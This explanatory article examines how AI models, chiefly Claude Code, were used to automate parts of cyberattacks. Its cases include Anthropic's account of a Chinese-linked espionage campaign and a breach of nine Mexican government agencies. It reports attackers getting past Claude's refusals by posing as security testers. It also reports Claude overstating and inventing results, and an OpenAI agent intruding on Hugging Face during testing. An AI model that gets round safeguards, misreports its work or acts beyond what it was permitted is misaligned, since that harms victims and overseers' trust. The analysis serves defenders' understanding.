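# Check Point's July 2026 finding that AI largely automates cyberattacks, and the Claude Code cases behind it

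## How a network intrusion works and what it means to automate one

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and everything the attacker does once inside. For decades people did most of this work themselves and used software for the tedious parts. On 14 July 2026 Check Point Research, the intelligence arm of the security firm Check Point Software Technologies, argued in a report that more of the work had shifted to software. Its vice-president, Lotem Finkelstein, said AI now does in minutes what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days, according to *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, a story on the report in Singapore's The Straits Times. The story's two main cases were a Chinese-linked espionage campaign in 2025 and a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that began in late December of that year. In both, the attackers worked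 largely through Claude Code, a programming tool sold by the American AI company Anthropic. The importance of the finding depends on which parts of an intrusion AI took over and how much a human still decided.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, though they don't agree on how many. *Common Cyber Attacks* lists four. CESG, the information-security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote that paper with CERT-UK in about 2015. According to IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework*, MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14 "tactics", each a goal that the attacker pursues at a given moment. Six stages are enough for a simple case, such as an intrusion at Harrow Freight, a fictional haulage company with 300 employees, a booking website and a payroll system.

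The attacker first chooses a target. They may pick Harrow deliberately, perhaps because it carries parts for an arms manufacturer. Or they may never have heard of Harrow and find one of its machines while scanning large parts of the internet for any machine with a weakness.

The attacker then searches for weaknesses, reading what Harrow's staff have put on LinkedIn and what its technicians have asked on support forums, and using software to scan the company's machines and learn which programs they run. The attacker hopes to find a vulnerability, a software flaw they can use. Suppose the booking website depends on a program whose maker published a fix in March, and Harrow has not installed it.

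Initial access is the first entry into the network. Here the attacker takes control of the web server with an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability. A guessed or stolen password might also have worked.

The web server holds little worth stealing, so most of the attacker's work, known as post-compromise activity, is still to come. The attacker explores, collects passwords, works out which other computers the server can reach, and moves from one to the next, which is called lateral movement. An administrator's account is especially valuable because it gives access to many other machines. Once the attacker reaches the payroll and customer records, they copy the data out of Harrow's network, a step called exfiltration. They then sell the data, demand money not to publish it, or read it for intelligence. Some attackers also leave a way back into the network, which they may use themselves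 or sell.

Even before AI, some of this work mostly took patience, such as scanning thousands of machines, trying long lists of passwords, or reading through a stolen database. Writing an exploit for a flaw that nobody had yet published took skill, and so did finding a way through an unfamiliar network, where much depends on local arrangements that no manual describes. *Common Cyber Attacks* separates "commodity" tools, which anyone can download and use fairly easily, from "bespoke" ones, which specialists build for a purpose. A bespoke exploit can become a commodity within days of its discovery. CESG observed that even the most motivated attackers, who had the persistence for an attack in several stages, frequently relied on off-the-shelf tools. Persistence may therefore have set serious attackers apart as much as secret techniques did. This is relevant to the effect of AI because, as Sophos'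 *A double-edged bleeding edge* points out, AI models do not tire or need breaks.

### From the scanner to the coding agent

In one sense, automated attacks are decades older than language models. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, have long used programs that scan for publicly known vulnerabilities, and attackers use the same programs. Worms automate more of the attack, because once released they spread from computer to computer without anyone steering them. Melissa, a worm from 1999, exploited macros, the small programs that Microsoft Office documents can contain.

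But a worm's author decides in advance what it will do. If the author did not foresee a network's layout, the worm fails there or keeps repeating what worked elsewhere. Similarly, a scanner can list 40 possible weaknesses at Harrow, but a person then has to judge which of them an attacker can use.

A chatbot can help with that judgement, but only by producing text. The person has to run the suggested command and copy any error message back into the conversation. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step towards a goal. If a programmer at Harrow asks one to find out why the booking page is slow, it can list the files, open the settings, query the database and try another route when it runs into an error, all without the programmer's help.

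Much the same activity is security work when the goal is different. A penetration tester also lists machines, reads settings, checks which passwords open which systems and writes small programs to see whether they run. This is lawful because the owner has given permission, but the commands don't show whether permission was given. An AI company that blocked all such requests would also shut out the defenders who need them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe how Anthropic, their employer, handles this overlap. They say its most capable models block some requests outright, such as help with ransomware, while riskier requests that could come from either attackers or defenders go through a programme for verified defenders.

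The new development is a machine that can choose its next step in a network it has not encountered before. The individual moves are mostly familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, on an intrusion of July 2026, describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not the moves. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, similarly said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that agents explore several paths of attack and correct their own errors in seconds and minutes. The MITRE catalogue has entries for techniques such as collecting passwords, but Guru and colleagues found none for an AI system deciding its next step in real time.

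This use of AI was also much less common than simpler uses, at least among the attackers Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used AI to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement. The team picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general.

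### Three degrees of automation

People use "automated" for very different arrangements. Sophos sorts them by analogy with driving: the human drives with AI in the passenger seat, the two share the driving, or AI drives and the human sets the destination. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows a scale from robotics that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It places the testing systems then sold as "autonomous" at Levels 3 to 4, because they still needed human oversight. Three degrees, distinguished by who acts and who decides, are enough to follow real cases.

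An intrusion is *AI-advised* when AI supplies information or material and a human acts on it. For example, an attacker asks a chatbot to write a convincing email to Harrow's payroll clerk, reads it over and sends it.

An intrusion is *supervised* when AI acts while a human sets the goals and approves the key steps. The attacker gives a coding agent Harrow's name, and the agent finds the outdated booking software and reports back. After the attacker approves the break-in, the agent works its way to the payroll system, and the attacker decides which records to take. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement in the Chinese-linked campaign.

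An intrusion is *unattended* when AI carries it out from start to finish without a human. Someone still has to build the system and start it, but nobody approves any step after that. The attack on Harrow would qualify if the attacker only named the company and the AI then copied the payroll without further human input.

The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to the degree of automation. If an agent carries out nine-tenths of the operations in an intrusion while a human spends a few minutes making every important decision, the intrusion is supervised. The degree can also differ between stages, so it is usually safer to describe how far AI automated a given stage than to label the whole attack. Sophos puts the Mexican breach in two of its categories because the attacker had AI both write scripts for a human to use and carry out parts of the intrusion directly.

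The International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In research settings, agents lost track of where they were in a long operation and failed to recover from simple errors. By November 2026, the report's statement was out of date for at least part of an intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed an attacker's system that turned newly published software fixes into exploits and launched them without a human.

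News accounts differ on how much of the attack that system automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack run end to end, with no human at any stage. But the Google statements quoted there and in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) cover only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Google also found scripts for later stages, but their presence does not show that AI ran them unaided. The evidence supports calling the attack unattended up to and including initial access, but does not settle whether the later stages were.

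### Where the evidence comes from

Investigators can find evidence of an attacker's use of AI in the AI provider's logs, on the attacker's own servers and on the victim's systems. Each source is incomplete, and much of the disagreement over particular cases arises because people saw different sources.

When an attacker uses a model that runs on the provider's computers, the provider can record the requests and answers. These records give the best view of which decisions the attacker made and which the model made. Anthropic could estimate from its records how much of the espionage campaign Claude had carried out and where humans had stepped in. But the company concedes that it sees only the use of Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that skilled attackers may prefer open-source models or other providers for this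 reason. The system Google found partly used models that ran locally, outside any provider's logs.

Attackers who use stolen accounts are harder to identify from an AI provider's logs, which would show their activity under the name of a legitimate customer. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and used AI at the company's expense. Help Net Security reports that the charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day. The logs may also record successes that did not happen, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

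Attackers sometimes leave a server open to the internet by mistake, which is how Google found its November case. The server held victims' data, the attack software and settings with comments in Russian. The victims' data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not use the comments to name a group or state. A server like this can reveal the use of several AI models at once, including ones that no provider monitors. But it shows only one machine at one moment, and cases found this way overrepresent careless attackers.

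A decoy can produce something similar. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a fake AI service and captured the full instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the makers intended but is little evidence of how well the agent would have done.

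The victim's systems show which accounts logged in, which machines they reached and which files left the network, but they show much less about who or what gave the commands. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's own AI tools used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. But the company could not tell which model was behind the agent, or whether that model ran at a provider or on somebody's own hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed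 that the agent was its own. The agent had broken into Hugging Face during security testing, as Moyo (2026) reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*.

Security companies automatically collect measurements, called telemetry, from many customers' systems. Telemetry covers more attacks than any single victim sees, but like a victim's own evidence, a record of a blocked attack may not show whether a person or an AI model composed it. Google is unusual because it can combine several sources of evidence. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 drew on Mandiant's work for victims, Google's own AI model Gemini, and separate research.

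Outsiders without these records depend on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the network addresses an attacker used. Other organisations can search their own logs for these traces to recognise the same attack. If Harrow published the address that its payroll data went to, another haulage company could immediately search its own logs for it. A match would help confirm the intrusion, but it would not show that AI had run it. Anthropic shared information with affected organisations and industry partners in 2025 but published no indicators in its account of the espionage campaign, so other defenders could not check that account against their own records. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes a section of indicators for a Russian espionage case.

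## 2025: from AI as assistant to the Chinese-linked espionage campaign

In the spring of 2025, AI mostly assisted people who carried out cyberattacks themselves. That April, Check Point Research wrote in its *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), the first of an annual series, that AI was helping attackers work more efficiently and on a larger scale. A year later, in the *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), Finkelstein summed up the earlier view of AI as a "force multiplier" that made existing techniques faster, cheaper and more accessible.

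Most of the company's examples from 2025 fit that description. Criminals used chatbots to write scam emails in languages they spoke badly, imitate voices, and find the valuable entries in large collections of stolen passwords. The leader of FunkSec, a ransomware group, said AI powered at least 20 percent of its operations. State-linked groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini to research targets and improve their code and phishing. A few criminal tools ran without a human, but they talked to victims by phone or chat and did not break into networks. Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security*, a summary dated 30 April 2025, described AI-built malware as "still maturing".

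In a chapter of its 2025 report on how defenders could use AI to look for vulnerabilities, Check Point Research wrote that most of the necessary technology already existed, and that the bottleneck was joining it into one workflow and making sure the results were accurate. The espionage group that Anthropic caught less than five months later had largely solved the workflow problem but not the accuracy problem.

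CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports a change that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saw in the company's records. In March 2025, Klein said, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot as they tried to build malware or scam messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster, and some then began letting it take actions itself.

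### The extortion case of summer 2025

The best-documented early example is a data-extortion scheme described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Over about a month, one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them and selling the key as ransomware gangs usually do. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

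The attacker used Claude Code at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, collected passwords, helped the attacker during live intrusions and disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft programs. It extracted medical records, bank details and documents under US arms-export controls. It then analyzed the victims' financial records to estimate how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes.

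How much of this the human directed is less clear, because Anthropic's own descriptions differ. In August, Anthropic wrote that the attacker let Claude make tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", and OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeats the remark. By November, when it had a more automated case for comparison, Anthropic wrote that humans in the extortion scheme had remained "very much in the loop".

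These statements can all be true if they describe different aspects of the operation. Claude evidently made some important choices, but the attacker had supplied standing instructions on methods and targets. Anthropic also described Claude's role in the break-ins as real-time support and guidance, which implies that a person was there to receive it. In the terms used earlier, the scheme looks supervised, with some AI-advised parts. Klein applied the phrase "end-to-end" to an operation that Anthropic later described as human-directed, so such phrases can mislead.

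Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing an automated screening tool for this kind of activity, and gave technical indicators to partners. The August report also described a Chinese attacker who had used Claude for nearly all the tactics in the MITRE catalogue.

### The campaign in six phases

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its systems and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. It spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and coordinating with authorities. On 13 November it made the case public and said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

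The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It did not name the victims, but said they included major technology companies and government agencies. Some news coverage confused the two numbers. The CyberScoop article opens by saying that 30 or more organisations were breached, but that was the number targeted.

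People first had to build a framework, the software that gave Claude Code its tasks and tracked the results. Klein called this the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

In the first, humans did nearly everything. They chose the targets and started the framework, which set Claude to work on several organisations in parallel. The attackers evaded Claude's safeguards by passing the work off as legitimate security testing.

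The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude catalogued each target's machines and services, examined how users logged in and listed possible vulnerabilities, keeping a separate record for each target. It found hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the organisation's internal network and picked out the databases most worth reaching. Humans ordered the reconnaissance but did not guide it. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then sent its findings to a human and did not start testing for weaknesses until the human had reviewed them.

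In the third phase, Claude looked for a vulnerability that would let the attackers in. It researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed by testing that it worked, and produced a report. A human who had played no part in finding the way in read the report and decided whether to go ahead. Once the human approved, Claude used the exploit to gain initial access and began exploring from inside.

In the fourth phase, after a human authorised it, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates inside the network, tried them on other systems (lateral movement) and recorded which systems each one opened. Claude chose which machine to try next, a kind of judgement that had previously required a skilled person. Humans reviewed the collected passwords and separately authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

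Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, work that once required a person to read the data. Humans then approved what the group would finally take. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude had already created an account through which the attackers could return and had downloaded the results before that approval. The human may therefore have been deciding which data to keep more than whether to take any. Anthropic does say that humans decided both the scope of exfiltration and the retention of data.

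The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others and needed no human decision. Claude kept records of the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. These records let an operator resume after a break or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its lasting access to other teams for longer operations.

Anthropic estimated that a human had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions over a whole campaign against one target, and described this involvement as minimal. CyberScoop's reporter found at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work, and described the human review as "constant". The two accounts hardly differ on the facts, and both describe a supervised intrusion. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic,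 since it still needed a human operator. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly thought the attackers had handed off large parts of their work, while humans still held the key elements together.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which is the best-known figure from the case. The company says it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it published no calculation.

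At the peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could have typed them. Anthropic's announcement at first said thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected the figure the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material, because a model explaining things to a human reader would have written more.

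The speed of the requests is strong evidence that a program was sending them. It is weaker evidence about who or what was choosing the next step, because an ordinary scanner also works faster than any typist, and the attackers' framework followed some steps its builders had set in advance. The content of the requests would show more about this, but outsiders have not seen it.

Anthropic published two examples with timings, in which Claude worked for hours and human review took minutes. The last column below adds the human share of the total time, calculated by pairing the shortest human time with Claude's shortest and the longest with Claude's longest.

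| Example | Claude's work | Human review | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a vulnerability | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3.2 to 4.0 percent |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4.0 to 5.3 percent |

In the first row, for instance, 2 minutes of review and 60 minutes of AI work make 62 minutes, of which the human supplied about 3 percent. Matching these review times to these task lengths is an assumption. The human share would be 14 percent for a one-hour task with a 10-minute review, and under 1 percent for a four-hour task with a 2-minute review. Still, 3 to 5 percent is the natural reading, and it is well below Anthropic's own figure of 10 to 20 percent of total effort.

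The two figures differ mostly because they cover different amounts of work. Each timing covers one stretch of an intrusion and its review. Human effort over a campaign would also include choosing the target, starting the framework, authorising the use of passwords and dealing with whatever went wrong. It would also include checking Claude's results, which Anthropic says the attackers had to do carefully. In two minutes, a reviewer can read and approve a summary but can hardly test whether a list of stolen passwords works.

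The human share of the effort also depends on how it is measured. Suppose that Claude Code sends 2,000 commands to the computers of Harrow Freight, the fictional haulage company, over three hours, while a human spends ten minutes reading and approving two summaries. The human does 0.1 percent of the work if it is measured by commands and approvals, about 5 percent if it is measured by time, and all of it if only the decisions to break in and to take the payroll count. Anthropic has not said which unit its percentages use. Its figures for AI and humans add up to 100, so it may have calculated the human figure by subtracting the AI figure from 100.

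Anthropic also applies the percentage to different things in its two accounts. In the full report, it attributes to AI 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work, which by definition excludes strategy. In the shorter announcement, it applies the same numbers to "the campaign". Anthropic doesn't make clear in either version whether building the framework counts. If it does, the human share would have been high for the first target and lower for each one after that, because the group could reuse the framework.

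Klein also told CyberScoop that he thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This is an estimate of uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and may be a more useful measure for defenders. The estimate is rough, because Klein did not say how long the ten people would have needed or how many people the group employed, including those who built the framework.

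### The limits Anthropic reported

Anthropic wrote in its report's summary that Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results before relying on them, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

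The errors matter more in an intrusion than in many other uses of a chatbot. If Claude wrongly reports that it has an administrator's password, the next several steps may fail, and failed logins can alert the victim. Human checking protects against this but takes time that automation was meant to save. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's apparent productivity was lost to checking.

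The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source programs that penetration testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own. Their custom work went into connecting these programs to Claude. Anthropic took this as bad news because other groups can copy an attack that needs no rare tools. It warned that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

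That prediction fits poorly with Klein's account of the framework, since a group without skilled developers might have failed at the step he called hardest. This case alone is evidence that AI multiplied the output of people who were already capable, but not that beginners could do the same with it. By the second half of 2026, however, other attackers were working in a similar way.

### The dispute over the disclosure

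Security researchers began to object within a day, largely to what the report left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including domain names, file signatures and the attackers' tools, and noted that Anthropic had supplied none of it.

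Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that intrusion reports usually include indicators, and that defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators on 8 October, five weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, along with its assessment that another suspected Chinese group was using language models.

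Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them to the public. This answers the complaint only for the defenders who received the indicators and could use them to search their own systems.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, where the model had gone wrong, or how often humans had to step in. Even public indicators would not have settled how much of the work AI did. Anthropic's figure of four to six human decisions per campaign partly answers the last of Easterly's questions, but the others remain open. It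 is also unclear what the 80 to 90 percent is a percentage of. An ordinary network scanner can produce thousands of operations without any AI. If Claude started such a scanner with one command, it is unclear whether Anthropic counted one operation, thousands or none.

Other critics doubted that current models could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Several researchers said that AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools, as *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports.

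This was the weakest of the objections even at the time. Anthropic had not described the agent as working without human input, and Klein denied that it did. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Murray, who was otherwise sceptical of the report, did not find the basic claim surprising, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code does for its ordinary users. But Murray doubted that the attackers had got it to work more reliably than those users do.

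The low number of successes supports that doubt. The attackers went after about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a few. Murray thought Claude's false reports might explain why. That is possible, but Anthropic did not say why the other attempts failed, and its own intervention may have cut some of them short. There is also no comparison to show whether a human team would have done better or worse against the same targets. The low success rate is a good reason not to call the campaign highly effective, but it is weak evidence of how much of the work was automated, since an agent can carry out a failed attack as independently as a successful one.

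Beaumont is right that the techniques were off-the-shelf, and Anthropic had said so too, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. If defenders already know how to detect each technique, a well-run network has no new kind of attack to prepare for. But many networks are poorly run. Daniel Card, a security professional who dismissed the disclosure as a marketing stunt, complained in The Stack that most organisations cannot get people to choose decent passwords or install fixes on the servers they know about, and that attackers wreck them with simple scripts. He meant that AI was a distraction from these failings. One could equally conclude that such organisations should worry about familiar attacks that AI can run cheaply and continuously. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude gave attackers speed and scale, but asked whether this was enough to make them prefer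 it to other kinds of automation, given its limitations.

The attribution to China also raised doubts. A well-known security researcher who goes by The Grugq asked why Chinese attackers would need Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Saade also found the choice odd, because a state group could have used a private model instead of one run by an American company that was likely to notice. She suggested that the group may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and the group may simply have chosen Claude Code because it was good at the job.

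Klein gave CyberScoop some of Anthropic's reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and its targets matched what Anthropic took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Working hours are circumstantial evidence and fairly easy to fake. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not disclose everything, and Anthropic published none of the underlying data.

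On 14 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, objected to accusations "made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, The Star reported. His denial adds little information either way, but independent researchers were raising similar concerns about the evidence. Publicly, the group's link to the Chinese state still rests on Anthropic's assessment.

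Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. He told Chris Murphy, a US senator who had expressed alarm at the case, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had released open models. Anthropic sells AI, and its report ends by advising security teams to adopt AI for defence, so it had a commercial interest whether or not LeCun was right about regulation.

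Anthropic's stake in the report does not make it wrong, and parts of it reflected badly on the company. Anthropic admitted that attackers had used its product against governments and large companies, that its safeguards had not stopped them at first, and that the product had often misreported its results. A purely promotional report would probably have left those things out. But Anthropic made the model, held the logs, chose which facts to release and supplied the headline number, and no outside investigator has published a check of that number against the logs.

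Anthropic at first remained the only source on the campaign, even after Congress took an interest. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic to request its testimony, and the letter's account of the campaign came from Anthropic's own report. The hearing took place on 17 December. The official record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists as witnesses Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a Google vice-president and two other executives from outside Anthropic. No witness came from an organisation identified as a victim, because Anthropic had not identified any.

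## December 2025 to April 2026: the breach of nine Mexican government agencies

About six weeks after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese-linked campaign, an attacker began using Claude Code to break into Mexican government networks. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, were testing new ways to monitor attackers online when they found long, publicly visible conversations between the attacker and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit announced the breach in late February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April. It delayed the full report to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

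The material came from servers the attacker controlled. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes Gambit's inventory, which includes 1,088 instructions typed by the attacker, 5,317 commands executed by AI, more than 400 attack scripts, and 2,597 intelligence reports written by an OpenAI model.

A second security company, Trend Micro, came across the same attacker separately. Its paper *Vibe Hacking* describes a campaign against Latin American governments and companies that the firm had followed since late 2025. Trend Micro found a server that exposed the attacker's conversations with an AI agent, and it used Gambit's indicators of compromise to confirm that both firms were describing the same group. The two firms may have read many of the same files, so their agreement is good evidence that the files are genuine but weaker evidence of what happened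 inside the victims' networks.

Gambit stood to gain from the publicity, since it announced the breach alongside its public launch and $61 million in funding. But it gave other defenders information they could check, which Anthropic had not done publicly in November.

### Seven weeks of intrusions

The attacker began preparing in November 2025, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report. The intrusions started in late December with the federal tax authority (SAT). Claude refused to help at first, but about 40 minutes later the attacker was running code on a live government server with its help. At one point Claude revised an exploit eight times in seven minutes.

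Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attacker took 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards. SOCRadar says those 40 minutes also included the break-in.

Trend Micro found that the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The attacker compromised a water utility in Monterrey later in January, and the campaign ended in mid-February, after about seven weeks. Claims Journal, reporting Gambit's first findings, wrote that the activity lasted roughly a month. Live Science reported two and a half months, which is too long unless it includes some of the preparation.

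The attacker mainly wanted identities. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Claims Journal that the attacker asked Claude where else to find such data, which suggests that some later targets were opportunistic. Inside the tax authority's systems, the attacker built a service that looked up taxpayers' current details and used them to forge official tax certificates. That points to fraud, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) calls the breach financially motivated. Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved. In February it was still unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

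Gambit found that the attacker had compromised several of the organisations manually, Cybersecurity Dive reports. AI did most of the technical work in the campaign as a whole, but it would be wrong to count the breach as nine AI-run intrusions.

### How the attacker divided the work

Claude Code wrote and revised exploits, ran commands on the victims' machines, gained administrator privileges and helped the attacker move through the networks. Gambit attributed about 75 percent of the remote commands to Claude Code.

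Once inside the tax authority, the attacker used a program to collect technical information from 305 internal servers, such as their settings, running programs and passwords, and send it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. The model returned the 2,597 reports, or about 8.5 per server. SOCRadar's more detailed account shows that the reports were mostly about the servers themselves, although Live Science describes the analysis as making sense of stolen documents. The reports helped the attacker navigate the network in search of citizens' records.

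This matters because exploring an unfamiliar network is slow. Suppose an attacker gets into Harrow Freight and finds 30 servers with names like "srv-14". The attacker has to work out which one runs the payroll, which ones share an administrator's password and which are old enough to exploit. With 305 servers, a person working alone would probably look at only a few promising ones, whereas GPT-4.1 could go through them all.

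Check Point Research found that the attacker then used GPT-4.1's output to set tasks for new Claude sessions. A human was still involved. Simpson described the reports as plans for the human operator, listing which internal targets to attack next and which passwords to use. Claims Journal also reports that when Claude ran into problems, the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice, for example on lateral movement or the chance of being detected. In the terms used earlier, that advice made parts of the breach AI-advised, while Claude's work on the victims' machines was supervised.

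### What the command counts show

Gambit counted 5,317 commands and 1,088 typed instructions over 34 sessions. The attacker therefore delegated an estimated 4.9 commands per instruction. Each session averaged about 156 commands and 32 instructions.

Claude took about five steps, on average, for each instruction the attacker typed. At Harrow, the attacker might tell Claude to find where a server stores its customer records. Claude could then list the files, open the settings, find the database, log in and check what it contained.

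The attacker delegated a substantial amount of work to Claude but stayed involved. Trend Micro read the conversations and found that the attacker used Claude mainly as an assistant, supervised it, and interrupted to correct it when it went in the wrong direction.

Very different ways of working could produce the same averages. If half of the instructions were questions or comments that led to no commands, the other half produced nearly ten commands each. The attacker may also have watched Claude closely during the break-ins and left it alone while it copied data. Commands also differ greatly in how much they achieve.

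The 5,317 commands may not be the same as the 75 percent of remote commands that Claude generated, because Gambit may have counted the two differently. For instance, some of Claude's commands may have run on the attacker's own machines, and would not count as remote. If the two figures do describe the same commands, there were about 7,100 remote commands in total, and about 1,800 of them came from somewhere other than Claude.

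The attacker typed about 120 instructions for each of the nine organisations, while Anthropic estimated four to six critical decisions per target in the Chinese-linked campaign. Most typed instructions are not critical decisions, so the higher count is not evidence that this attacker delegated less.

The counts are even less informative about skill, because an expert who knows exactly what to ask for and a beginner who asks Claude to sort everything out could both average five commands per instruction. The attacker prepared for weeks and connected two companies' models into a working system, which took some competence, but also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and carelessly left the records of the whole operation exposed. I think the attacker was probably a capable organiser with gaps in technical knowledge, but we can't tell from the logs how far they would have got without AI.

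The figures also don't measure time saved. The 40 minutes and the seven minutes are elapsed times, and there is no measurement of how long the same work takes without AI. Gambit's claim that AI let one person do the work of a team is plausible given the 305 servers, but it is an expert judgement that nobody has tested by having a team attempt the same intrusions by hand.

### Refusals, and the AI companies' responses

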